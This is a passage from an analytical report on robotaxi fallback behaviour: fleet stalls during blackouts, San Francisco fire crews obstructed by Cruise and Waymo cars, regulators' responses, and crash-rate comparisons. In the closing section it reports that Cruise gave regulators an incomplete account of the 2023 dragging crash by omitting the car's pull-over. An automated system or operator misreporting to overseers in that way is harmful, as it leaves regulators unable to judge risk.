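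A time limit on waiting for remote help is the best protection against a lost connection, because it is the only remedy that doesn't need a connection to work. It is also the most dangerous remedy if designers apply it to every kind of wait. It makes sense for a car stopped at a dark traffic signal, but not for one that may have hit someone, as the Cruise dragging showed. The software therefore has to track why the car is waiting.

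Backup connections are less controversial. Smith asks whether Waymo's cars can use several phone networks, or something other than a phone network. A second connection would help when one provider fails or a crowd overloads it. But if the fault in June 2022 lay in Cruise's server, the company would have needed a backup server instead. Two phone networks can also fail together if their towers lose power in the same blackout. In December 2025, a faster connection would not have helped because the staff handling the requests were overloaded.

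Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. If 200 stopped cars stood in lines of five, a first-come, first-served system might spend its time on cars blocked by the cars ahead. With triage, the staff in the example could answer all 40 lead cars in two minutes. But the company's software must know which car is blocking which, and the cars behind may still need their own answers when they reach the intersection. Triage also makes passengers in low-priority cars wait longer, and it doesn't increase the number of answers per minute.

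In the example, hiring enough people for the worst hour would take 30 workers instead of ten, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in emergencies. But on-call workers still need time to start work, and the queue grows within minutes.

The remaining option is to withdraw the fleet early. Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so it can react sooner. Timing matters because the cars also need help on the way back. Suppose each of the 300 cars in the example is 15 minutes from its depot and sends three requests on the way. Staff would need 45 minutes to answer all 900. If each car instead parked within five minutes' drive and sent one request, staff could answer all 300 in 15 minutes. This supports Waymo's decision to park its cars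 first and bring them back in waves, and it may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after the service had stopped.

Withdrawing cars early also has drawbacks. It strands people who were counting on a ride, possibly when other transport is failing too, as some subway service did during the blackout. The cars need legal parking spaces and enough charge to reach them, which some lacked on July 4. Many alarms will also be false, since most power cuts end before they cause a jam. Waymo's cars operated well for the first few hours on December 20, so a cautious operator would have cancelled thousands of trips before it was clear that anything was wrong.

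A company could limit these problems by withdrawing in stages. It would first refuse new trips in the affected area and then park empty cars, while cars with passengers finish their trips. It would have to set the thresholds in advance. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written about robotaxi emergencies with Smith, wants regulators to make companies take part in simulations of such events, according to Smart Cities Dive. A simulation could show whether staff notice the surge in time. In the invented example, a manager who took ten minutes to confirm the problem would find more than 170 cars already stopped.

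## Keeping clear of fire and ambulance crews

The fleet-wide jams lasted for many minutes or hours, but at a fire, a single stopped car can obstruct the crew within seconds, because they may need the stretch of street it occupies.

Just after 4 a.m. on April 5, 2022, San Francisco's Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck on 17th Street. Normally the engine would have driven around it, but a Cruise car approached from the other direction and stopped beside the truck, blocking the street. The car had no human driver to move it, so the engine had to wait until the garbage collector ran over and moved the truck.

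This account comes from the *Unusual Occurrence* reports that San Francisco Fire Department officers filed about encounters with driverless cars between April 2022 and August 2023.

### Why stopping is a poor default at an emergency

Drivers have to make way for a fire engine with its lights and siren on, so a car is often right to stop for one. Stopping is also better than driving on among people on foot. In two incidents, it would have been safer than driving on. In June 2022, a driverless car stopped in front of charged hoses at a working fire, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. In July 2023, a Cruise car failed to slow down and narrowly missed a firefighter who was helping a truck back into its station.

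Stopping helps only if the car is somewhere the crew doesn't need. The software stops the car when it can't find a way through the flashing lights, hoses, people in the road and fire engines parked across lanes, and by then the car is often already inside the emergency scene. Firefighters pull ladders out of the back of a ladder truck, so they can't get the ladders out if a car is stopped six feet behind the truck, as a Cruise car was on August 15, 2023. A stopped car can also block the positions from which the truck's mounted ladder can reach a window, or the one clear lane an ambulance needs to leave.

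The car and the crew can then end up waiting for each other. The crew keeps its warning lights on because it is still working, and the lights seem to keep the car where it is. Several crews dealt with this by turning their lights off:

- On June 15, 2023, a Waymo stopped on Interstate 280 when an engine came up with its lights on. The crew switched them off so that the car would drive on, because a stationary car on a freeway endangers everyone behind it.
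- On August 6, police at a crash scene turned off their warning lights and moved the patrol car that was protecting the scene, so that a Cruise car could "reset" and turn away.
- On August 21, a Cruise car stood in front of a station and kept Truck 12 inside. It eventually drove off after the crew had turned off all the truck's lights.

Turning off the lights didn't always work. On August 11, Truck 12's crew had tried it behind another Cruise car and ended up driving over construction cones to get past. Turning off the lights also removes the warning that protects the crew from other drivers.

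A human driver who meets a fire scene can usually turn around. After two Cruise cars stopped facing each other beside parked fire trucks, an officer suggested programming them to go around the block, as most people do. That would be a better default than stopping. A car already inside the scene should leave the way it came if the path is clear, and stop only if every movement looks dangerous. Koopman and Widen's proposed rule about clearing the travel lanes for fire trucks would have helped on 17th Street, but it would not be enough where the crew also needs the curb.

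### Five scenes in San Francisco

The fire department's reports are one-sided. The officers who wrote them were often annoyed, generally had no access to the cars' data, and estimated many of the times. But they usually wrote the reports within a day or two and often recorded license plates and incident numbers. The reports also describe similar problems with both companies' cars.

Waymos kept Engine 2 in its station twice in one week. On the morning of June 5, 2023, the crew had a call about a person short of breath, but a Waymo carrying a passenger was stopped in front of the engine bay. The passenger got out and walked away. An officer climbed in and told a remote worker to move the car at once. The officer wrote that the worker was "flustered". The car took more than two minutes to move. Two days later, another Waymo blocked the same bay during another medical call. It took more than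 eight minutes to get the car into manual mode so that somebody could drive it, and the crew filed a "failure to complete assignment" form.

On July 14, Truck 5 arrived at an apartment building on Post Street shortly before 4 a.m. Fire was coming out of a top-floor window, and the building was fully occupied. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both positions from which the truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, gave up and parked on the far side of the street. The Cruise car drove on by itself once the truck was out of its way.

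A storm on March 21 brought down trees and overhead trolley wires on Clay Street. The transit agency cut the power, and Engine 41 closed the block with caution tape and signs. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape and caught a low-hanging wire on their roof equipment. They dragged it uphill for half a block, went through a second line of tape, and stopped in the next intersection as the wire tightened. Two Cruise employees came and manually backed the cars half a block downhill to release the wire. The officer did not record how long this took, but noted that it would have been much more dangerous if the wire had still been live. The cars' main failure was driving into the scene, and stopping was the right response once the wire was tight.

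On August 5, firefighters were putting out a burning car near the Legion of Honor museum when a Waymo turned into the scene and stopped between the fire and the engine. The firefighters had to carry a charged hose around it. Members of Truck 14 then got in, switched the Waymo to manual mode and drove it to a safe spot. The report gives Waymo's response time as 25 minutes, so the crew probably saved a lot of time by not waiting for the company.

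The last case also involved a vehicle fire, on Silver Avenue at about 4:20 a.m. on August 21. Other drivers saw the scene and made U-turns. A Cruise car approached fast, ran over the hose and stopped just short of the engine. While the crew was finishing, the car drove around the corner and stopped again about 50 feet away, blocking that street with its hazard lights on until a Cruise technician arrived. The officer estimated the total time at about 45 minutes. The hose was undamaged, but in May a Cruise car ran over hoses outside Station 2 and apparently caused several thousand dollars of damage.

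None of the reports on these five scenes describes an injury caused by the delay. Several other calls that robotaxis delayed turned out to be false alarms, or the fire department cancelled them before the crew arrived. The reports are therefore good evidence that crews lost time, but not of how much harm the delays did.

Even short delays can matter. On August 7, 2023, fire chief Jeanine Nicholson and other officials presenting the city's case warned the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*). At that rate, a fire would grow by about 40% in the 30 seconds that Truck 5 waited on Post Street. Not every fire grows that fast, but a crew can't know in advance which ones will.

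### The disputed ambulance delay

On the night of August 14, 2023, a man was badly hurt at Seventh and Harrison streets, and two Cruise cars stopped at the scene. He later died in the hospital. Even if the cars were in the way, they may not have delayed his ambulance, and a delay may not have affected whether he survived.

Harrison Street has four one-way lanes. According to the ambulance crew's two reports, a fire engine stood across the left lanes, near a police car, to shield the patient, and the two Cruise cars had stopped in the right lanes. Police tried to take manual control of the cars and failed. After loading the patient, the crew had to find an officer to move the police car before the ambulance could leave. One paramedic wrote that "this delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor" outcome. The patient died about 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital.

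Cruise denied this in a statement that appears in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*. The company said that one car left as soon as the light turned green and that the other stayed in its lane to yield to the people directing traffic. It also said that traffic kept flowing to the right of the stopped car and that the ambulance "was never impeded".

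Cruise also showed its footage to reporters. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) found that one car appeared to have left before the crew loaded the patient. The other car stayed until after the ambulance had left. Several vehicles, including another ambulance, passed it on the right, and the patient's ambulance drove past it about 90 seconds after he was on board.

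The video contradicts the paramedics' recollection that both cars were still there during loading. A recording is better evidence of where the cars stood than the memory of someone treating a dying patient, although Cruise chose what to release. By then the crew could apparently have driven past on the right, but they may not have noticed, or may have judged that moving the police car was quicker.

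After the patient was loaded, the cars could have delayed the ambulance by at most 90 seconds, and probably less, since the crew needed part of that time to get ready to drive. The footage of the departure does not rule out an earlier delay. Nicholson replied to Cruise that "seconds matter" and that the problem was reaching the patient, but police and an engine crew were already treating him when the ambulance arrived.

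It is even harder to establish whether a delay affected his chances of survival. The paramedics recorded the lowest possible score for consciousness, gasping breaths and no pulse in his limbs, and attributed his death to severe blunt-force trauma. A patient in that condition may die however quickly the ambulance leaves. Showing that a delay contributed to his death would require a medical estimate of what those seconds could have changed, and the paramedics' reports don't include one.

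A month later, the city confirmed that one of its own buses had struck the man and that the driver had not noticed (SFist, 2023). The city also said that the fire chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs". The bus collision explains the man's injuries, but neither it nor the chief's position on the death shows whether the cars delayed the ambulance. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* therefore goes too far in taking the city's statement to mean that Cruise was not at fault. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the cars stood in lanes at an emergency scene and may have briefly delayed the crew.

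Video can also exaggerate a robotaxi's effect on an emergency response. After a shooting wounded nine people in San Francisco in June 2023, police and the fire department told NBC News that a robotaxi at the scene had not delayed anyone, although a widely shared clip seemed to show it obstructing emergency crews.

### The collision with a fire engine

Three days after the ambulance dispute, a fire engine hit a Cruise car in the Tenderloin. The car had entered an intersection on a green light shortly after 10 p.m., and the engine appeared to be on its way to an emergency. Cruise said the car's only passenger went to the hospital with injuries it believed were not severe (Fortune (2023)). SFist reported that a firefighter at the scene told a local television station the car had failed to yield. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city.

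This crash was not a fallback failure, although it often appears on lists of robotaxi stalls. The car was on a normal trip and, by Cruise's account, drove into the intersection because the light was green. The crash raises questions about ordinary driving, namely whether the car detected the fire engine in time and whether it should have yielded. The fire department's incident report dated August 17 describes a different event, in which two Cruise cars stalled behind a traffic crash at Fulton Street and 26th Avenue around midday.

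The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. Earlier braking for sirens would reduce collisions at intersections, but if the software stops the car wherever it is every time it detects a siren, it will produce more cases like Engine 12's. The software has to determine whether the car should hold back or get out of the engine's way.

### How crews move a car with no driver

A firefighter can usually get a human driver to move with a wave or a shout. Nicholson and colleagues explained that with a driverless car, the same request may have to go through a dispatcher, customer service, a remote advisor and field staff. Each step can add delay.

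| What the crew tried | Example | Time or result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting someone to answer | Cruise, April 26, 2023: firefighters pounded on the windows until one opened | A couple of minutes |
| Asking remote staff to move the car | Cruise, April 20: the car backed out while an officer held traffic | 8 to 10 minutes |
| Asking remote staff to move the car | Waymo, April 25: the worker understood, but the car stayed put | The truck took another street |
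| Taking manual control | Waymo, April 29: the remote worker refused permission | Crew told to wait for a technician |
| Waiting for field staff | Cruise, July 28: an employee came to drive the car away | 17 minutes in all |
| Waiting for field staff | Cruise, July 27: the crew backed around the car instead | Help about an hour away |

Reaching the company can be the slowest step. During the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes that night. A hotline that works on a normal day can fail in a citywide emergency, when there are more stalled cars and more urgent calls.

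The car may still not move after a remote worker answers. On April 25, 2023, a Waymo blocked Truck 11 on a street with a single lane between parked cars. The officer asked the remote worker to pull the car into the driveway next to it. The worker replied, "yes, I understand", but the car didn't move, and the truck had to reverse out. Two months later, Waymo's support team told the crew of Engine 1 that it could not back a car up remotely. While still dealing with the car, the crew received a call about an unconscious patient and had to reverse the engine out.

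These failures result from letting remote staff advise the car without driving it. That limit is reasonable, since steering a car among pedestrians over a delayed video link could injure someone. Some firefighters share this concern. On July 28, a crew at Station 5 put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had driven up to their truck. A Cruise employee suggested removing the cone so that someone could move the car remotely. The officer left the cone in place until a person arrived to drive the car.

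Manual control is often the fastest way to move a car, because it requires only a person in the driver's seat and permission to drive. In the spring of 2023, Waymo's remote staff refused that permission at least twice. In one case, the car's windows started to roll up while an officer was leaning in to argue for permission. By June and August, crews were getting Waymos into manual mode, and the company now sometimes asks for this help itself. The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* describes a 911 recording in which a remote worker asks a dispatcher to have officers drive a Waymo away from a road closure because "our car is not able to turn around".

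Letting crews drive the cars saves time in treating a patient or fighting a fire, but it takes a firefighter or police officer away from other work. Mary Ellen Carroll, of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained that first responders were providing "roadside assistance", according to Futurism. Stanford CIS says first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of these cars. Each car takes up little of a crew's time, but it does so when the crew has the least to spare. A police officer directing traffic can't safely leave an intersection to discuss one vehicle with a remote worker.

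When crews can't move a car, they try to keep it still. On February 9, 2023, a Waymo crept toward a main water line at a fire. Police lit a flare in front of it, got the car into park and waited for Waymo to collect it, according to KALW (2023). *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (Ionescu, 2023) describes how firefighters smashed the window of a Cruise car that had driven into a fire scene. Crews also used wheel chocks. One held a Cruise car on April 20, but on June 28 a Waymo drove over another, made a U-turn and left.

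Pushing and towing are poor options during an emergency response, because a car with its brakes locked doesn't roll freely and a tow truck must first get through the same traffic. Towing makes more sense after the emergency, or when the car's battery is empty, as it was for some of the Waymos stranded on July 4, 2026.

Companies have responded to complaints about these delays partly by offering training. Waymo told the August 2023 meeting that it had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters in how to reach the company, free passengers and disconnect the power. The city replied that the training did not address its current problems and that separate courses for each company were a burden. It wanted better training for the remote advisors, since both companies had attributed some of the incidents under review to advisors' errors. It also wanted the cars to recognize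 caution tape, cones and wires more reliably.

Both kinds of training are useful. A firefighter who knows how to switch a Waymo to manual mode can save several minutes, as the crew at the Legion of Honor did. But training crews only shortens a stall that has already happened, and crews have to learn another procedure for every new company. At the March 2026 hearing on the blackout, Waymo again pointed to training, this time for 1,000 local first responders through an online program, but Supervisor Mahmood was not satisfied.

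### A "clear pattern" in 2026

Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire in Austin's bar district, killing three people and injuring 15. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. According to The Austin Chronicle, an emergency medical services commander told the city that about eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

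Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a rider near the shooting, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Waymo said the car met a blocked road, began a U-turn and briefly yielded when it encountered emergency vehicles, CarPro reported. Within two minutes of arriving, a police officer had spoken to the company through the car's speaker and driven the car into a parking garage, and local officials said the car had not significantly hindered the response (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

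The officials' assessment is believable, because the ambulance had another route and the city had sent many crews. On a street with no alternative, the same two minutes could have been much more serious. Waymo's explanation also shows how yielding to an emergency vehicle, which is usually correct, can fail, because a car that yields halfway through a U-turn is likely to block the road.

That year, officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators in a private meeting that the cars' performance was getting worse. Carroll described "backsliding of some things that had improved upon", according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. The officials' view deserves weight because they deal with the cars regularly. But Waymo's fleet had also grown, and crews would meet more stuck cars even if each car had improved somewhat. Telling the two explanations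 apart would require incident rates per mile or per emergency scene.

On July 8, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous several months. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this "unacceptable" in the letter, which its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also announced publicly.

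Morrison wrote that the inability to handle such scenes "represents a functional insufficiency". The term comes from ISO 21448, which covers inadequate designs, so companies could not excuse the cars by showing that nothing had malfunctioned. He also rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and the San Francisco reports support him. A large city has fires and medical calls every day, and a robotaxi fleet operating around the clock will encounter them regularly.

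In its letter, NHTSA asked companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to prioritize interactions with first responders. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions and would use its enforcement powers against developers who did not address significant safety concerns. But the letter did not name any company, give the number of incidents or set a maximum time for moving a car. A company could therefore tell NHTSA it was working on the problem without committing to a result that anyone could check.

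The letter also called the trend "recent", although San Francisco's firefighters had been reporting blocked engines, hoses and scenes since 2022. The city had made more specific requests at the 2023 meeting, where it asked companies to mark emergency sites more quickly as areas to avoid and offered its public alerts and street-closure data to help. HAAS Alert, a company that took part in the meeting, sends digital warnings to vehicles when an emergency crew is on the scene.

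If an alert had led Waymo to close the area to its cars within five minutes of the first 911 call in Austin, the car might not have reached Nueces Street. The company could still have offered a pickup a few blocks away for people trying to leave the shooting. An alert is less useful when a car reaches a fire at about the same time as the first engine, or before anyone has reported the fire. The software then has to recognize the scene by itself, as the other drivers did on Silver Avenue.

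Robotaxis don't need an alert to avoid blocking fire stations, because the stations are already on their maps. In its 2022 safety plan, Cruise told regulators that its cars would avoid pulling over in front of them. A car that must stop near a station could be designed to clear the driveway first, and a remote worker could treat any stop there as urgent without waiting for the crew to knock on the window. These measures would not help in most emergencies, but they could have allowed Engine 2 to leave its station on June 5 and 7.

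## Counting the harm and comparing it with human driving

NHTSA's July 2026 letter did not include the number of incidents. To judge whether a fallback does more good than harm, a regulator needs that number, the miles the cars drove, and a baseline. The right baseline depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis should compare them with the human drivers they would replace, while an engineer choosing between a stop in the lane and a pull-over should compare two versions of the same car.

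### What each record captures and misses

The main federal record is a set of crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold to roughly the level of damage at which drivers must call the police.

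The reports need a lot of cleaning. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. After they removed incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, 736 remained. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of these to the police.

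A stall that leads to no crash doesn't appear in this record, even if it keeps a fire engine in its station for eight minutes. The Cruise dragging appears only as one crash, because the car had already hit the pedestrian.

California also collects reports of disengagements, in which a test car leaves automated mode, but these are a poor record of fallbacks. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found that a human driver initiated 86% of the disengagements from 2022 and 2023. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of what happened.

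According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), companies previously did not have to describe stoppages in detail, so the commission's quarterly reports do not fill the gap. The commission now counts a stop once a car has been unable to proceed without outside help for 120 seconds. This threshold filters out ordinary hesitation but also excludes some serious obstructions. On Post Street in July 2023, for example, Truck 5's crew gave up on a Cruise car after 30 seconds.

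Fire department logs include such short delays, but only the ones someone had time to write up. They also don't record how many miles the robotaxis drove or how often human drivers got in the way.

Social media video can show where a jam happened and roughly how many cars were in it. It rarely shows how long a car had been stopped or whether anyone needed the space, as with the widely shared clip of the June 2023 shooting. People are also more likely to film a stuck robotaxi than a double-parked van, because the robotaxi is unusual. Video is therefore useful for finding incidents that companies have not disclosed, but not for estimating how common incidents are.

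### Why the 2023 totals disagree

The best public figures for 2023 come from a hearing on August 7, three days before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted. The CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records the answers of both companies and the city. The City and County of San Francisco's slides for the hearing, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), give the city's overall count. Consumer Watchdog (2023), an advocacy group, cited a smaller city figure in a letter that week.

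| Who reported it | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | January 1 to July 18, 2023 | Stuck cars that needed field staff, with or without passengers | 177 |
| Waymo | January 1 to June 30, 2023 | Stops on public passenger trips, in places other road users would not expect, that ended in a retrieval | 58 |
| San Francisco | Start of driverless service to August 2023 | Reports of bad stops, erratic driving and illegal moves by any company | Almost 600 |
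| Consumer Watchdog, citing the city | January to early August 2023 | Abrupt stops, blocked traffic, wrong turn signals and obstructed crews | Over 240 |
| Fire department | January to August 7, 2023 | Written reports of interference by any company | 55 |

Cruise's total leaves out every car that blocked a street and then drove on, including the one on Post Street. Waymo's total leaves out those too, along with every car that was not serving a passenger. The city's total includes bad driving unrelated to a fallback, and it depends on people noticing and complaining. Julia Friedlander of SFMTA told the commission that the city had recently discussed a handful of incidents with the companies, none of which had been classed as a retrieval or a minimal-risk condition.

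The same problem explains why the companies counted fewer incidents involving emergency crews than the fire department did. Cruise searched its 177 retrievals for keywords and found two that involved first responders, who it said had been able to get around the car. Waymo found four among its 58 retrievals. The fire department had 55 reports because a car can delay a crew even if no technician later has to collect it.

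Cruise also reported 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes and said its cars got through 98% to 99% of them without help. That total works out to one encounter every 12 or 13 miles, whereas Waymo reported one about every 100 miles. Since both companies were driving in the same city, they were probably counting different things, and neither company's success rate means much without its definition of an encounter.

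The two sides disagreed about the trend. Friedlander said monthly incidents had grown significantly during 2023 and peaked in June. Waymo said its rate per mile in June was 80% lower than earlier in the year, and Cruise also reported a steady fall. Both sides could be right, because the cars were driving more. According to the CPUC, driverless passenger mileage rose from about 138,000 in the quarter beginning in December 2022 to 672,000 in June to August 2023. With nearly five times the mileage, an 80% lower rate would produce about as many incidents as before.

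Later figures have the same weakness. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo would not say, at a public CPUC conference in January 2026, how many cars had stalled in the previous month's blackout. SFCTA later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was roughly the number of stops Waymo had disclosed, and only 829 cars were in the area. Under Cruise's 2023 definition, the same evening would have produced about 64 events. The City and County of San Francisco had reports of three incidents that directly affected the fire department's response, and said its records were incomplete.

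### One rate per mile

Only Cruise gave both a count and a usable mileage. Its 177 retrievals in almost 2.1 million miles come to about 85 per million miles, or about one every 12,000 miles. Cruise said the rate had improved to one every 30,000 miles in June.

This rate covers all retrievals, including those not caused by software failures. Cruise attributed about 54% of them to product features such as tablets, windows and doors, 22% to people interfering with the car and 7% to lost service. In the remaining 17%, or about 30 cases, remote staff were too cautious and told the car to stop when it didn't need to, a problem that better driving software would not fix.

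Cruise also claimed that it retrieved a car with a passenger on board only once every 79,000 miles. There were 26 such retrievals, so the company must have counted all its miles, including those its cars drove empty. If the cars had passengers for half of their miles, the correct figure would be about one retrieval every 40,000 of those miles.

Waymo said only that its 58 stops occurred over "hundreds of thousands" of miles. The rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 290 stops per million miles, so these figures don't show which company's cars got stuck more often.

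### The injuries that robotaxis may prevent

The strongest defense of robotaxi fallbacks is that the cars prevent far more injuries than their stops cause. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58.

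Waymo counts its own crashes from federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of about 82%. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

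The comparison group is everyone who drives in those areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for estimating how robotaxis change the safety of a city's streets. The comparison doesn't show whether robotaxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver or a professional taxi driver, and Waymo says there is no public data for comparing them with taxis.

The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. They used a different method, reading the crash narratives and keeping only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries.

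In San Francisco, the reduction in all crashes was only 35%. The study may understate Waymo's advantage there, because the human figures cover the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. The study is also not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage data and two of the three researchers had co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. But those ties can't easily explain such a large difference.

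Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%, a measure that doesn't depend on whether anyone was inside.

The results don't extend to other companies because, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, no other company's mileage was available. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes of this kind in a little over five million miles, or roughly seven or eight per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo and 2.4 for human drivers in the San Francisco area. Dense streets would account for part of the gap. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Cruise's claim at the August 2023 hearing that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment.

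For Waymo, the defense holds up well against ordinary stalls. The company's figures imply about 3.1 injury crashes prevented per million miles. If its cars got stuck as often as Cruise's did in early 2023, they would need about 27 retrievals for each injury crash prevented. If each retrieval delayed 20 people by ten minutes, preventing one injury crash would mean a total of 90 hours of delay spread over 540 people, which most people would probably accept.

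But the crash record doesn't justify the cars' fallback of stopping in the lane. If Waymo found a way to stop at the curb instead, its cars would presumably still prevent nearly all of the 841 crashes and cause less obstruction. A good crash record can excuse a bad stopping rule only if the two are linked. They may be to some extent, because the caution that makes a car stop when its software is unsure could also prevent collisions. The comparison with human drivers can't settle this, but Waymo could test it by replaying its stops in simulation with a different fallback.

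### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo says its analysis counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, so it covers part of the danger from stalls. Compared with human driving, the reduction is smallest, at 48%, for front-to-rear crashes, the type an unexpected stop is most likely to cause. These made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Stalls may not have caused them, because a car waiting normally at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS study, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

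Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist swerves around a stalled robotaxi and a van hits the cyclist, the crash does not count against Waymo. The same rule applies to the human figures, but it undercounts harm more for whichever group makes more unexpected stops.

The crash rate doesn't account for delay. A bus full of passengers can wait 40 minutes behind a stopped robotaxi without changing it. It also excludes a patient harmed when an ambulance arrives late because of a robotaxi, since the injury did not come from a crash.

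Even a rate of stalls per mile would not show how many happen at once. A hypothetical fleet that drives 10 million miles a year and has 100 stalls would have the same rate whether the stalls were spread over the year or all happened in one district, at even intervals over a single hour. If the fleet had five field crews, and each needed 15 minutes to reach and clear a car, they could clear at most 20 of the 100 cars during that hour.

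| | Spread over a year | Within one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Average time a car is stopped | 15 minutes | A little over 2 hours |
| Total time that cars are stopped | 25 hours | 215 hours |
| Most cars stopped at the same time | Usually 1 | About 85 |

The second version causes more than eight times as much stopped time at the same rate per mile. The real difference would be larger, because the cars would block one another, the field crews and the side streets that an ambulance could otherwise use. Besides the average, a regulator would need to know the largest number of cars stopped at once and how long they were stopped.

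Averages are just as weak as evidence about rare, severe events. At the August 2023 hearing, Cruise said its cars had driven over three million miles safely. The company later estimated that a collision like the dragging might happen as often as once every 10 million miles. Even at that rate, a fleet would have about a 74% chance of driving three million miles without one, so the clean record was weak evidence that the fallback was safe.

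Waymo has driven much farther, but it says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over that distance. Deaths caused by a fallback alone should be far rarer, so a company has to look for the risk in testing and near misses instead of waiting for deaths to show up in its crash rate.

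### Human drivers block crews too

Defenders of robotaxis can reply that human drivers also double-park, fail to make way for fire engines, and flee collisions, as the Nissan's driver did in October 2023. California law punishes drivers who don't yield to emergency vehicles with a $490 fine and a point on their license, which suggests that some drivers don't yield. The city's 55 reports cover only robotaxis, so they can't show that human drivers are any better.

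The 55 reports of obstructed crews came from perhaps three million robotaxi miles, or about 18 per million. Human drivers cover about eight billion miles a year on surface streets in the San Francisco urban area. If only a tenth of that is in the city, a rough calculation suggests that human drivers would have to cause about 9,000 comparable obstructions between January and early August to match the robotaxis' rate. The fire department handles over 160,000 calls a year, so that would be about one obstruction for every 11 calls.

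Human drivers might well get in the way that often if a few seconds' hesitation counted. They seem less likely to cause that many delays long enough for an officer to report, because crews can wave them on. But officers may report robotaxis more readily because the vehicles are new and the city is collecting complaints about them. The calculation makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that robotaxis obstructed crews more per mile than human drivers did in 2023.

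SFMTA complained in 2023 that the existing reports left large gaps in what regulators knew about both the good and the bad effects of robotaxis. A fair comparison would need at least these data:

- **Stops:** the time, place, duration and cause of every unplanned stop in a traffic lane, including those that end without a retrieval.
- **Miles:** each company's driverless mileage by month and area, with and without passengers.
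- **Emergency delays:** the seconds that crews lose to all vehicles, whether or not a human is driving.
- **Nearby crashes:** collisions between other road users who were trying to get around a stopped vehicle.

Companies already have most of the first two. The third is harder to get, because busy crews can't log every driver who is slow to pull over. A fire department could instead review a few weeks of camera footage from a sample of its engines and apply the same definition of a delay to robotaxis and human drivers.

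## What operators must disclose and what the rules now require

A regulator investigating a robotaxi crash depends on the company for most of the evidence, because the company has the video and the software logs. After the crash on October 2, 2023, Cruise told its regulators about the Nissan, the impact and the car's first stop. It did not point out that the car had then performed its fallback maneuver, pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it. Officials most needed to know this when deciding whether Cruise's other cars should stay on the road.

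### What Cruise told officials and the press

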